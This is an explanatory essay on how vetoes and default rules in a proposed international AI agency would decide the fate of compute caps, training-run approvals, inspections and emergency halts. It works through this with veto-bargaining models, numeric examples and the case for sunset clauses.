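# Vetoes and default rules in an international AI agency: when a veto keeps a restriction in place and when it blocks one

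## What an AI agency would decide and what a veto does

An international AI agency is a proposed body through which states would set common limits on the training of advanced AI models and check that developers follow them. One template is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes safeguard standards for nuclear material and inspects nuclear sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) gives the AI agency three tasks copied from the IAEA: developing safety standards, monitoring and inspecting, and promoting research and shared access to the technology. Any worldwide approach depends on cooperation between the United States and China (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026), and both would probably insist on a veto. The effect of that veto would depend on the rule that applies when the members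 cannot agree.

As of December 2026, no international agency has the power to restrict AI training. On 23 November, at the close of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wants them to develop it within a year and to set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

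Existing bodies have milder functions. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, was not meant to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online. A UN scientific panel gives all governments the same evidence. Also in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists its aims as cooperation, governance and AI that benefits everyone, and mentions no power to stop anyone training a model. Proposals for stronger institutions were still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage in April, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

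### FLOP and the compute cap

Training an AI model means running a very long calculation on specialised chips. Its size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A compute cap limits the total number of these operations that may go into training one model. An agreement could separately limit the speed of the chips, which is measured in operations per second.

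A chip that performs 10¹⁵ (a one followed by fifteen zeros) operations a second would take about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A thousand such chips, sharing the work without losses, would take less than twelve days.

Proposals set thresholds by training computation because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because the chips come from a few suppliers and are fairly easy to track. Computation is a rough measure, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes it as an initial filter for models that may pose a high risk. The paper also notes the objection that the link between computation and capability is an observed regularity, not a law of nature. The treaty proposals it reviews set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some would require supervision of models above the threshold, some would ban them, and some would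 allow only a joint international laboratory to build them. Domestic thresholds have been at or above the top of that range. The European Union's AI Act singles out models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a Biden administration executive order required developers to report on models above 10²⁶.

For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That estimate comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that favours halting the race to superhuman AI. The draft sets a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would rule out new training runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1.

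### What the members would vote on

The members would have to set the cap and revisit it regularly. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, so a fixed cap permits stronger models every year. Scholefield and colleagues found review periods in the proposals ranging from a couple of months to a year. Some reviews would lead to proposals to lower the cap, though others might lead to proposals to raise it if safety research went well or industry pressed hard enough.

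An agency could also decide whether individual training runs go ahead. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer needs no approval below 10²² FLOP, but the authorities set up by the agreement must approve and monitor every run between that figure and the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include approval by an authority before training begins.

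An exemption would allow something that the general rule forbids. For example, Scholefield and colleagues reviewed one plan that reserves all training above 10²³ FLOP for a single international laboratory, and another that does the same above 10²⁴ FLOP. States would presumably also ask for smaller exemptions, such as one for a medical model or a defence ministry.

Inspections require decisions about who may enter which data centre, and on whose orders. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared provide for on-site inspectors, and six provide for challenge inspections, which a state can request where it suspects a breach. Finally, an agency might order an emergency halt to a run already under way. Scholefield and colleagues would let a network of government AI safety institutes pause development when the risks are unacceptable. Four of the eight proposals include kill-switches,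 which are hardware controls that shut chips down.

An agency's technical staff could make some of these decisions without asking the member states. A veto matters wherever the states make the final decision.

### Vetoes and defaults

A veto is one member's power to stop a decision that the others support. A veto holder is a state that must consent before a decision can pass. If the members reach no decision, the default rule determines whether the chips in the data centre run or stand idle. Political scientists call this default the reversion point.

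Under a restrictive default, an activity stays forbidden or capped unless the members agree to allow it, while under a permissive default, it stays allowed unless they agree to restrict it. Tightening a rule makes it stricter, and loosening it makes it less strict.

Suppose an agency has two members, State A and State B, and each holds a veto. A company in State A plans a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. State A wants the run to go ahead, but State B thinks it is too dangerous.

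If the agency's rules require approval for every run of this size, the members vote on whether to approve the company's run. State A votes for approval and State B votes against it, so the motion fails and the company is not allowed to start.

Now suppose runs of this size are allowed unless the agency forbids them. The members vote on whether to forbid this one, with State B in favor and State A against. The motion fails again, and this time the company goes ahead with the run.

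In both cases, State A supports the run, State B opposes it, and the two have equal voting rights. Only the default differs, and it determines whose veto counts. Under a restrictive default, State B can stop the agency from loosening the rule for this company, while under a permissive default, State A can stop the agency from tightening it.

The default matters only when the two states disagree, which rivals may do often. If both want the run, it goes ahead under either rule, because they approve it under the first and don't prohibit it under the second. If both oppose it, they stop it by withholding approval under the first rule or prohibiting it under the second.

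### Why great powers ask for a veto

The best-known veto is in the UN Security Council, which has fifteen members. Article 27 of the United Nations Charter requires nine votes for any decision. Except on procedural matters, the nine must include the concurring votes of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In practice, a permanent member vetoes a resolution only by voting against it, so one that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, as the United Nations' *Voting System* explains.

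The permanent members wanted this power because Article 25 of the Charter commits all UN members, including them, to carry out the Council's decisions. The four governments that sponsored the UN's founding conference in 1945 (China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) explained their position in a statement reprinted in the United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's voting practice. They wrote that the great powers could not be expected to take on an obligation to act in so serious a matter because of "a decision in which they had not concurred". They added that the veto was nothing new for them. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, every Council member could block a substantive decision, and the new formula took that power away from the smaller states.

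Supporters of the veto also made a threat. *Living with the Veto* (2026), from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, recounts how the US senator Tom Connally told delegates that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and then tore up a copy of the draft. The League of Nations had faltered without the United States, and few wanted to repeat that. The permanent members have since used the veto heavily, 320 times by the end of 2025, on 264 draft resolutions and amendments.

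A state asked to let foreigners decide what its AI companies may train could easily reason as the sponsors did. But their reasoning depends on a default that the statement does not discuss. States have no new duty to act until the Council votes for one, so a permanent member can use its veto to stay free of new duties. If the duties had applied from the start and ending them required a vote, each permanent member could have used the same veto to keep the others bound.

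Giving a few members a veto is one of several ways to divide power in an international body. Under unanimity any member can block a decision, while under majority voting no member can block one alone. Under weighted voting some states have more votes than others, often based on their financial contributions or the size of their economy. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey by a research group, describes the trade-offs. Unanimity makes joining safe and compliance likely, but decisions are slow. Majority voting is quick, but states that expect to lose votes are reluctant to join. Weighted voting attracts powerful states at the expense of weak ones. In the decades after the Second World War, about 45% of international organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. Unanimity was more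 common among small organisations and those concerned with security.

Weighted voting can also give a member a veto that isn't written into the treaty. The International Monetary Fund needs 85% of the votes to amend its rules, and the United States alone has enough votes to block an amendment. For an AI agency, how much agreement a decision requires matters more than whether a power is formally called a veto. The more agreement is required, the more often members will fail to reach a decision and the default will apply.

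### A different default for each kind of decision

International organisations seldom use one voting rule for everything. The International Seabed Authority, for example, governs mining of the deep ocean floor. According to Forethought, its council takes procedural decisions by majority, most substantive ones by a two-thirds vote plus a majority in each of several groups of states, and decisions on distributing benefits by unanimity. An AI agency could likewise use different defaults for different types of decision. The table shows what a failure to agree would mean for each decision described above.

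| Decision | No agreement, restrictive default | No agreement, permissive default |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the compute cap | The cap written into the founding agreement applies | No cap applies until the members choose a number |
| Single training run | The run does not start | The run starts |
| Exemption | The project must obey the general rule | The project goes ahead |
| Inspection | Inspectors enter the site | The site stays closed to them |
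| Emergency halt | The run stops until the members agree to resume it | The run continues until the members agree to stop it |

Once a cap takes effect, its level normally stays the same until the members change it, so a veto can block either an increase or a decrease. If the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, one state can veto a rise to 10²⁵ and another can veto a cut to 10²³. The default therefore restricts training above the cap and permits training below it.

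An agency might give State A and State B each a veto over both starting a run and halting it. State B could then keep a run from starting by refusing consent. But if State B consented and alarming test results arrived a month later, State A alone could keep the run going. An agency with a strict rule for approvals could therefore be quite weak in an emergency, and State B, knowing this, would have good reason to approve fewer runs.

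If an agency has several defaults, its members may also disagree about which one applies. Further training of an existing model might count as a new run that needs approval, or as the continuation of an old run that needs none. The sponsors of the UN Charter foresaw a similar problem with procedural matters, on which no permanent member has a veto. In a 1945 statement, they held that permanent members could veto the preliminary decision on whether a matter is procedural. An AI agency that copied this rule would need another default for when its members cannot agree on what kind of decision they are making.

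## How the default determines what a veto protects

A vote on a single training run has only two outcomes, but a compute cap can take any value, so two states that disagree about the cap may still find a number they both accept. Whether such a number exists depends on the cap that applies if they fail to agree.

### Proposals and fallbacks

The standard model of this problem comes from a study of local spending in the United States. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) considers an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that residents must approve in a referendum. The superintendent wants the largest budget possible. Residents can only vote yes or no, and if most vote no, the school gets a fallback budget that the law fixes in advance.

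Suppose a resident wants the school to spend $10 million and the fallback is $8 million. If she minds overspending as much as underspending, she will vote for any budget up to $12 million. If the fallback is zero, she will vote for anything up to $20 million, because the alternative is no school. The superintendent therefore gets more money when the fallback is worse.

Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing their model in Oregon, where school districts could raise an amount based on their 1916 spending each year without a vote. In many districts that amount was zero. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts with a low guaranteed amount will spend more than districts with a high one.

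*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) describes a model with one proposer and one veto holder, using the US Congress and the president as its example. The model also fits an agency in which two states hold vetoes, since either state can propose a rule and the other can veto it.

### Two states and a compute cap

Suppose State A and State B are the agency's only members and must agree on a cap on computation. A cap of 25 here means 10²⁵ FLOP. State A prefers a cap of 25. State B prefers 27, which allows a hundred times as much. Each state judges a cap by its distance from the one it prefers, so State A likes 24 and 26 equally.

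One state makes a single proposal, and the other accepts or vetoes it. After a veto, the default applies. Each state knows the other's preferences. If the second state likes the proposal and the default equally, it accepts the proposal.

A state accepts any cap that is at least as close to its preferred cap as the default is. If its preferred cap is *p* and the default is *q*, it accepts caps from *q* to 2*p* − *q*, which is equally far from *p* on the other side. With a default of 24, State A accepts caps from 24 to 26, and State B accepts caps from 24 to 30.

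If State A proposes the cap, it asks for 25, its favourite. State B accepts, because 25 is closer to 27 than 24 is. If State B proposes the cap, it would prefer 27, but State A would veto that and keep 24, so State B proposes 26, the highest cap State A will accept.

Either way, the two states loosen the strict default cap, even though each could veto the change, because neither wants a cap that low.

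With a default of 26, State A accepts caps from 24 to 26 and State B accepts caps from 26 to 28. The only cap both accept is the default, so no change can pass, whoever proposes it.

A default of 30, or 10³⁰ operations, is effectively no limit, because a million chips each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 32 years to reach it. With this default, State A accepts any cap from 20 to 30 and State B accepts any cap from 24 to 30. Both ranges include State A's favourite cap, 25, and State B's, 27, so whichever state makes the proposal gets its favourite.

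The same calculation gives the result for other defaults:

| Default cap (power of ten) | Result if State A proposes | Result if State B proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 25 | 27 |
| 24 | 25 | 26 |
| 25 | 25 (no change) | 25 (no change) |
| 26 | 26 (no change) | 26 (no change) |
| 27 | 27 (no change) | 27 (no change) |
| 28 | 26 | 27 |
| 29 | 25 | 27 |
| 30 | 25 | 27 |

### The gridlock range

The gridlock range is the set of existing rules that no proposal can replace. In this example it runs from 25 to 27, the two states' preferred caps.

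If the default is below 25, both states accept a slightly higher cap because it is closer to what each wants. If the default is above 27, both accept a slightly lower cap for the same reason. If the default is between 25 and 27, State A vetoes any increase and State B vetoes any decrease, because the change would move the cap further from what that state wants.

This result requires only that each state likes a cap less the further it is from the state's favourite, in either direction, so it holds even if distance isn't measured in powers of ten. The exact compromises, however, depend on how distance is measured. If State A counted individual operations instead, 10²⁴ would be much closer to 10²⁵ than 10²⁶ is. With a default of 24, State A would then accept nothing above 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so State B could get a cap of only about 25.3 instead of 26. The gridlock range would still run from 25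 to 27.

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis builds a general theory of government on this idea. He starts from the winset, the set of policies that can replace the existing one. The winset is empty when the existing policy is inside the gridlock range. As veto holders' preferences move further apart, fewer policies can replace the existing one. If State B preferred 29 instead of 27, for example, the gridlock range would be twice as wide.

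Adding a veto holder can also widen the range, but often it changes nothing. Tsebelis (2000) explains in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that a new veto holder has no effect if its preferences lie between those of the existing ones. If State C preferred 26, it would veto only changes that State A or State B would have vetoed anyway, but if it preferred 23, the range would extend down to 23. An agency could therefore give vetoes to several moderate states without making decisions harder, while a single extreme state could block many changes.

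A veto holder can also be inside a state. If State B's legislature had to approve every change and preferred a cap of 28, the gridlock range would run from 25 to 28, even though State B's government would accept a lower cap.

Taking vetoes away can make change easier. For years, the governments of what is now the European Union made decisions by unanimity, so each had a veto. The Single European Act, which they signed in the mid-1980s, introduced qualified majority voting, under which a large majority can outvote the rest. Tsebelis credits the new rule with a surge of legislation that completed the single market within five years. The governments that gave up their vetoes presumably wanted a single market already, so the voting rule may not be the only cause.

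### Defaults that both states dislike

In the model, a default that is very bad for both states, such as no cap at all, makes it easier for them to agree, because there are many caps that both prefer to it. They cannot agree on a replacement when the default is a tolerable compromise, such as a cap of 26.

But a bad default gives more power to whoever makes the proposal. With a default of 28, the strictest cap State A can get is 26. With a default of 30, it can get 25, because State B is more eager to avoid the default. State A is in the same position as the school superintendent, who gets a larger budget when the alternative is no school.

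The right to propose makes no difference when the default is inside the gridlock range, because no proposal can pass. It changes the result by a factor of ten when the default is 24, and by a factor of a hundred when the default is 30. An agency's founders would therefore need to decide who drafts proposals as well as who can veto them. This could be the agency's staff, a rotating chair, or any state that wants a change. Tsebelis finds an early version of this point in the Roman historian Livy, who wrote that the tribunes could not share in government while they had only a veto and their opponents held executive power.

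In 1976, members of the US Congress wanted to review federal programmes from scratch at least every five years, partly to get rid of wasteful ones. Romer and Rosenthal warned that such reviews could help agencies get larger budgets. If a programme's funding would otherwise fall to zero, legislators who want to keep it may accept an inflated request. For programmes that most legislators want to continue, a moderate fallback budget could control spending better than a fallback of zero.

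The model assumes that the other state can only accept or reject the proposal. That state might instead announce in advance what it will accept. *Veto Games* (Miller 2000) shows that a veto holder whose threats are believable can take over much of the proposer's advantage. Suppose the default is 30 and State A has the right to propose. If State B can bind itself to veto everything except 27, State A's best choice is to propose 27, because it much prefers 27 to 30. But State B may have difficulty making State A believe the threat, because if State A proposed 25 anyway, State B would do better to accept it than to veto it and end up with 30.

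Bad bargaining can also leave a default in place even when both states prefer another cap. With a default of 28, State A might insist on 25. State B would veto that, since 28 is closer to its preferred cap, and 28 would remain the cap. Miller contrasts this kind of proposer with one that looks ahead, asks for 26, and gets it.

If both states look ahead and know each other's preferences, nobody casts a veto, because neither state makes a proposal that the other will reject. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the number of vetoes cast is not evidence of how much power the veto gives. With a default of 24, State B proposes 26 instead of 27 because State A could veto 27, and the official record would show only a unanimous vote. The UN Security Council's 320 vetoes are therefore a poor measure of how much the veto has changed the Council's decisions. Those vetoes do suggest that real states misjudge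 one another, or that they sometimes put a doomed resolution to a vote to make a point.

### New evidence of danger

Suppose the cap is 26 and stays in force unless the states change it. If researchers then find evidence that large training runs are more dangerous than anyone thought, the effect depends on which state the evidence convinces.

If it convinces both, each might lower its preferred cap by 2. State A now prefers 23 and State B prefers 25, so the gridlock range runs from 23 to 25 and the existing cap of 26 lies above it. State B accepts caps from 24 to 26, so if State A makes the proposal, the new cap is 24. If State B does, it proposes 25 and State A agrees. Neither veto blocks the change, which tightens the cap by a factor of ten or a hundred.

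If the evidence convinces only State A, State A prefers 23 and State B still prefers 27. The gridlock range is twice as wide as before and still includes the existing cap, at 26. State A wants a cap a thousand times lower, but State B vetoes any reduction.

If the evidence convinces only State B, State B's preferred cap falls to 25, the same as State A's, and the two states agree on 25 at once. The evidence has to convince the state that has been blocking the change, because State A already wanted a lower cap and making it more alarmed achieves nothing.

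The evidence also has to change State B's view by enough, because the cap can't fall until State B prefers one below 26. If both states lowered their preferred caps by only half a power of ten, State B would prefer 26.5 and would still veto any cut from 26. Shared evidence may therefore accumulate for some time without changing the rule, and then make agreement possible fairly suddenly.

Loosening the cap also requires both states to agree. If safety research convinced both to raise their preferred caps by 2, they would loosen the cap to 27 or 28, depending on who proposed the change. If it convinced only State B, State A would veto any increase.

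State B may distrust a warning from State A's laboratories, especially if a lower cap would hurt State B's companies more. It might give more weight to a warning from a shared source, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI, if its own scientists sit on the panel. Even then, the two governments could accept the same facts but disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

Similarly, a state that cares about what models can do will want a lower cap each time algorithms improve. If developers came to need only a tenth as much computation for a given model, both preferred caps would fall by 1, to 24 and 26. The existing cap of 26 would then be at the top of the gridlock range, so State B would still veto a cut. Both states would want to lower the cap only after further improvements.

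The outcome changes if the existing cap is not the default. Tsebelis notes that the two are usually the same in national legislatures, but they need not be. Suppose the cap of 26 expires at each review, and unless the states agree on a new one, the default is 30, which is effectively no limit. The evidence has convinced only State A, which prefers 23, while State B still prefers 27. State B therefore accepts any cap down to 24. If State A has the right to propose, it can get 24, although State B has not changed its mind about the danger. If State B has that right instead, it gets 27, which is looser than the old cap. An expiry date can therefore end the gridlock without making a stricter rule likely.

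### Strict and lax rules get the same protection

Under these voting rules, vetoes protect whatever cap the founders set, as long as it lies inside the gridlock range. State A's veto would preserve a founding cap of 25, and State B's would preserve one of 27, which is a hundred times looser.

A veto doesn't protect caps outside the range. A restrictive default of 24 doesn't last because both states want to loosen it, and a permissive default of 30 doesn't last because both want to tighten it. A strict cap survives only while at least one veto holder wants a cap at least as strict. A supporter of tight limits would therefore need a restrictive default, a veto for State A, and a State A that still wants tight limits after its government changes or its own companies press for a higher cap.

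Tsebelis similarly argues that sharing power between several parties preserves whatever budget deficit a country already has. Italy, with many veto holders, kept its high deficits, while Switzerland kept its low ones. Some economists had argued instead that sharing power causes deficits, because each party demands spending for its own supporters. Tsebelis also found that parliamentary democracies with few veto holders passed major laws on working time and working conditions more often than those with many. For Tsebelis, whether this stability is good or bad depends on what one thinks of the existing policy.

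There is also evidence from negotiations over new European Union treaties, which need the consent of every member state. Slapin (2011), in *Veto Power*, tested whether the states that get their way are the large, rich ones or those close to the status quo, which can veto any treaty that goes too far. On the issues that governments negotiated in the Treaty of Amsterdam in the 1990s, the veto explained the results better. Small states that were sceptical of closer integration, particularly the Nordic countries, got what they wanted most often.

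Most of Slapin's statistical evidence comes from that one treaty, although his case studies of other negotiations, from Maastricht to Lisbon, support the same conclusion. He also argues that a veto protects a member in this way only if the others cannot credibly threaten to expel it or proceed without it. The United States and China are in a very different position from Denmark, and either might find it easier to leave an AI agency than Denmark would to leave the European Union.

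### When the assumptions fail

The model uses a single vote on a single issue, with known preferences and no side payments. It also takes each state's preferred cap as given, even if the state has misjudged the danger.

An agency would decide about inspections as well as caps, and a state might concede on one to gain on the other. Suppose the cap is 26 and inspectors visit each large data centre once a year. State A wants a cap of 25 and four visits, and State B wants a cap of 27 and two visits. Both states care as much about one extra visit as about a tenfold change in the cap.

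If the states vote on the cap alone, it stays at 26. But they could agree on a package with a cap of 25.6, about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and two visits a year. State A gets a lower cap and more visits. State B dislikes the lower cap but gets exactly the number of visits it wants, so the package is slightly closer to State B's ideal than the existing rules are, in straight-line distance on a graph of the two issues.

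With two veto holders and two issues, the rules that nobody can replace form a straight line between the two states' ideal combinations. Most possible starting points are off this line, so both states can usually gain from some change. With three veto holders, the line becomes a triangle and gridlock is more common, as in Tsebelis's diagram of the US House, Senate and president. States that negotiate each issue separately, perhaps because different ministries handle them, will miss some bargains that would benefit them all.

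Governments often hide what they would accept. A state may veto a proposal it prefers to the default, hoping for a better one. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) studies a proposer who does not know the veto holder's preferences and can keep making proposals.

Their central idea also applies to caps. Suppose the default cap is 30 and State A, which wants 25, makes the proposals. State B prefers either 28 or 26.5, and State A doesn't know which. If State B prefers 28, it accepts nothing below 26. State A could first propose 25, but a State B that prefers 26.5 might refuse and wait for State A to raise its offer to 26.

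State A can do better by first proposing a cap just above 28, much looser than it wants. A State B that prefers 28 accepts. A State B that prefers 26.5 refuses, because it likes 25 slightly better and expects State A to propose that next. The refusal reveals State B's preference, and State A can then propose 25 and stand firm. This is worth the risk if State A thinks State B is more than twice as likely to prefer 26.5 as 28. Otherwise, State A should propose 26, which State B accepts in either case.

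Ali and colleagues show that, under some conditions, a patient proposer can do about as well this way as if it could commit to its whole plan in advance. But the same bargaining can also end with the proposer giving way quickly and losing most of its advantage. The outcome depends partly on what the two sides expect of each other. The gridlock range still limits what can pass, but the caps in the table become much less certain, and states may veto proposals that would have made both sides better off.

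**Side payments.** State A might offer State B money, chips or support on another issue in exchange for a lower cap. In the example, cutting the cap from 26 to 25 moves it one step toward State A's preference and one step away from State B's. If both states value a step equally, State A's gain is only just enough to compensate State B. If State A values a step twice as much as State B does, it can compensate State B and still gain, so a deal is possible even inside the gridlock range. Tsebelis leaves such bargains out of his theory because allowing them makes almost any outcome possible. Such bargains also require trust if one state has to deliver first.

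**Repeated votes.** Voting again does not in itself change the result. Cameron and McCarty report that, if preferences are known and the default stays the same after a veto, the proposer makes the same offer however many chances it has. But once the states adopt a new cap, it becomes the default for later votes, so they may be reluctant to adopt it.

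## Why states hesitate to adopt rules they cannot later repeal

A state may vote against a restriction it would welcome this year, because the restriction would become the default for future votes. If the state later wanted to lift it, another state could veto the repeal.

### A ban that both states want

Suppose State A and State B decide in each of two years whether to ban very large training runs. There is no ban at the start, and any change needs both states' consent. The table shows what a ban is worth to each state, compared with no ban.

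| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous year | +3 | +1 |
| Calm year | +1 | −3 |

This year is dangerous. Next year is equally likely to be dangerous or calm.

Both states want a ban this year. If they adopt one with no end date, it will still be in force next year, because State A gains from it even in a calm year and would veto repeal. State B gains 1 this year. Next year it gains 1 if the year is dangerous and loses 3 if it is calm, an average loss of 1, so its expected total is 0.

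If State B refuses, it gets nothing this year. If next year is dangerous, the two states will adopt a ban and State B will get 1. If next year is calm, State B will refuse again and get nothing. Its expected total from refusing is 0.5, so it refuses a ban that would benefit both states today.

A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless the members renew it, solves the problem. If the ban expires after one year, State B gains 1 now and can expect another 0.5 next year, since it will renew the ban only if that year is dangerous. State A gains 3 now and can expect another 1.5.

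| Decision this year | Expected total for State A | Expected total for State B |
|---|---|---|
| Ban with no end date | 5 | 0 |
| No ban | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Ban that expires after one year | 4.5 | 1.5 |

State A would prefer a permanent ban, but State B won't agree to one. The sunset clause raises State A's expected total from 1.5 to 4.5. State A would do just as well by giving up its veto over repeal, because State B could then agree to the ban now and repeal it on its own in a calm year.

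State A could also promise to consent to repeal if next year is calm, but State B has little reason to believe the promise, because State A would gain by breaking it in a calm year. A side payment from State A might work better, since State A would gain 3.5 from a permanent ban and State B needs only a little more than 0.5 to accept one.

The result also depends on how likely a calm year is. State B gains 1 this year from a permanent ban and loses 3 if next year is calm, so it accepts the ban if the chance of a calm year is below one in three.

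### Voting to protect a default

In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) study the same problem over a long series of votes in which two players choose between two policies. Before each vote, events such as a recession or a security threat change how much each player likes each policy. If both vote for the same policy, it takes effect, and if they disagree, the existing policy stays. Either way, the policy in force becomes the default for the next vote.

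Each player prefers one of the two policies as the default. It votes for that policy unless the other is better today by more than a certain amount, which depends on how much the player expects the default to matter later.

An earlier version of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper (2011), includes a numerical example that we can apply to the ban. Suppose State A's support for a ban averages 1 and State B's averages 0.01, where a positive number means the state wants a ban that year. Events raise or lower both by the same amount, typically about 1. Each state weights next year's results 95% as heavily as this year's.

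The two states want different policies in 34% of years, but they vote for different policies in 77%. State B votes for a ban only when its support is above about 0.8, and State A votes to lift one only when its own support falls below about −1.25.

State B resists bans even though, on average, it slightly favours them. The default matters only in years when the states disagree, and in all those years State A wants a ban and State B does not. State B therefore wants "no ban" as the default, and gives up some bans it would like in order to keep that default.

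This behaviour reinforces itself. If State B expects State A to veto repeal more often, it has more reason to refuse a ban. State A then has more reason to keep any ban it gets, since State B will seldom agree to another. As disagreement becomes more likely, the default becomes more important, which gives both states more reason to be cautious.

If the players' preferences are far enough apart, they reach complete gridlock as they become very patient. They almost always vote for different policies, even though in some years both want the same one, so the policy stops responding to events. One player's patience is not enough to cause this. If the other player voted only on the current year's merits, even a very patient player would give up its preferred default when the other policy was good enough.

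According to the published paper, gridlock is possible even between players with almost identical preferences, if they are patient enough. The 2011 version suggests a reason. If events affect each player separately, neither can be sure which of them will want the next change, so both may vote very defensively. If the same events move both equally, such players have almost no reason to vote defensively. Two states that trust the same evidence about AI danger might therefore find it easier to adopt a ban, because each would expect the other to want repeal at about the same time.

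A vote against a ban is therefore poor evidence that a state thinks large training runs are safe. Chicago Policy Review's summary of the research, *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* (2017), makes the same point about legislators, whose voting records may not show what they believe.

### When an easy route to restriction backfires

An agency might try to favour caution by making bans easy to impose and hard to lift. This would work in a single vote, but over repeated votes it can have the opposite effect, as Dziuda and Loeper show with a three-player example.

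Suppose two of three states can impose a ban, but lifting it takes all three. One state leans towards a ban, and the middle state leans against. If a simple majority could both impose and lift bans, there would be no ban 69% of the time. If the states considered only the current year, the stricter rule for lifting bans would reduce this to 55%. But the middle state knows that the most cautious state could by itself keep a ban in place, so it hardly ever votes for one, and in the long run there is no ban 99.96% of the time.

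The effect depends on how far the middle state leans against a ban. If it were close to neutral, the rule could work as intended. Dziuda and Loeper suggest that a similar problem affects the US Congress, where some budget changes need 60% of the Senate if they raise the deficit but only a majority if they reduce it. Legislators who expect to want more spending later may refuse to cut the deficit now.

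Simple majority voting avoids the problem in this model, because the middle state can always reverse a decision it regrets. The United States and China would probably not accept majority voting in an AI agency. Yet an even earlier version of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper (2010), shows that the conflict over defaults can be so harmful that each player would rather let the other decide alone than keep their vetoes.

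### The case for sunset clauses

If every decision expires before the next vote, today's choice no longer affects tomorrow's default. The players can then vote for whatever suits current conditions. Dziuda and Loeper argue for sunset clauses on this ground. Supporters usually say that such clauses force legislators to check whether a law works, but in this argument the clauses also make the law easier to pass.

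A sunset clause still needs a suitable default. Dziuda and Loeper prove that a default fixed in advance is at least as good for the players' combined welfare as one inherited from the last vote, provided it is the right default for current conditions. If the same fixed default has to serve during both long dangerous periods and long calm ones, an inherited default can sometimes do better. The advantage is small in their examples, and they suspect it is small in general.

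Some governments already use rules, set in advance, that apply when legislators don't vote. The United Kingdom's income tax lapses unless Parliament renews it each year, and in Sweden and France pension rules adjust to life expectancy without a new vote.

Some evidence suggests that temporary laws pass more easily. In *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, Fagan and Bilgel (2015) studied bills in the US Congress of 2007–2008 and estimated that adding a sunset clause raises the chance that a bill becomes law by 60%, or by about 20% for the bills that had one. Legislators may add these clauses to bills that are already in trouble, which would make a simple comparison misleading. Fagan and Bilgel therefore used the number of children each legislator had, assuming that it affects a bill's chances only through the choice to add a sunset clause. That is a strong assumption, and the size of the effect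 is quite uncertain.

This model leaves out some drawbacks of sunset clauses. It has only two policies, so nobody gains from choosing which proposal to put to a vote. With many possible caps, an expiry date can help whoever proposes the next cap, as in the one-vote model. Expiry also lets State B end a ban in a year that it believes is calm, even if it is mistaken.

The states may also disagree about whether to include a sunset clause. In the two-year example, State A would get 5 from a permanent ban and 4.5 from a temporary one, so it might hold out for a permanent ban if it thought State B would give way. Dziuda and Loeper expect that negotiations over such clauses could also end in gridlock.

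### A cautious state and a trial

The same problem can keep a strict rule in place. Suppose the agency already bans very large training runs, and this year is calm enough that both states would gain from allowing them. In a calm year, allowing them is worth +1 to State A and +3 to State B. In a dangerous year, it is worth −3 to State A and +1 to State B. Next year is equally likely to be calm or dangerous.

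These numbers are the same as before, with the states' roles reversed. If State A agrees to lift the ban, it gains 1 this year. But State B would veto a new ban in a dangerous year, so State A's expected total is 0. If State A refuses, the ban can still be lifted next year if that year is calm, which gives State A an expected gain of 0.5. State A therefore refuses, although both states would benefit from lifting the ban now.

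In this case, the sunset clause has to apply to the permission. If large runs are allowed for one year and the ban then returns automatically, State A can expect 1.5 and State B can expect 4.5.

Which rules should expire therefore depends on the default. Under a permissive default, an expiry date on a restriction reassures states that may later want to lift it. If the default is restrictive, permissions should expire instead, to reassure states that may later want the restriction back. An agency that put expiry dates only on restrictions would not help a cautious state agree to a trial permission.

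State B would probably also fight harder against the ban's return if its companies had built large businesses on the new models during the trial. In 2010, the economist Bruno Strulovici found a similar problem with majority voting. Voters may avoid trying a new policy because a majority could find that they benefit from it and keep it against the interests of the rest. An automatic return to the ban would prevent this only if State B could not get the agency to change the date. Even then, any models trained during the trial would still exist.

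### Clumsy rules that are easier to repeal

States that cannot agree on a well-designed rule may sometimes agree on a worse one. Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues (2019), in *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments*, ask why governments often choose such rules, for example by imposing detailed technical standards on polluters when economists of different political views tend to prefer taxes. One possible reason is that a costly rule is easier to repeal, because even its supporters will want to end it when conditions improve.

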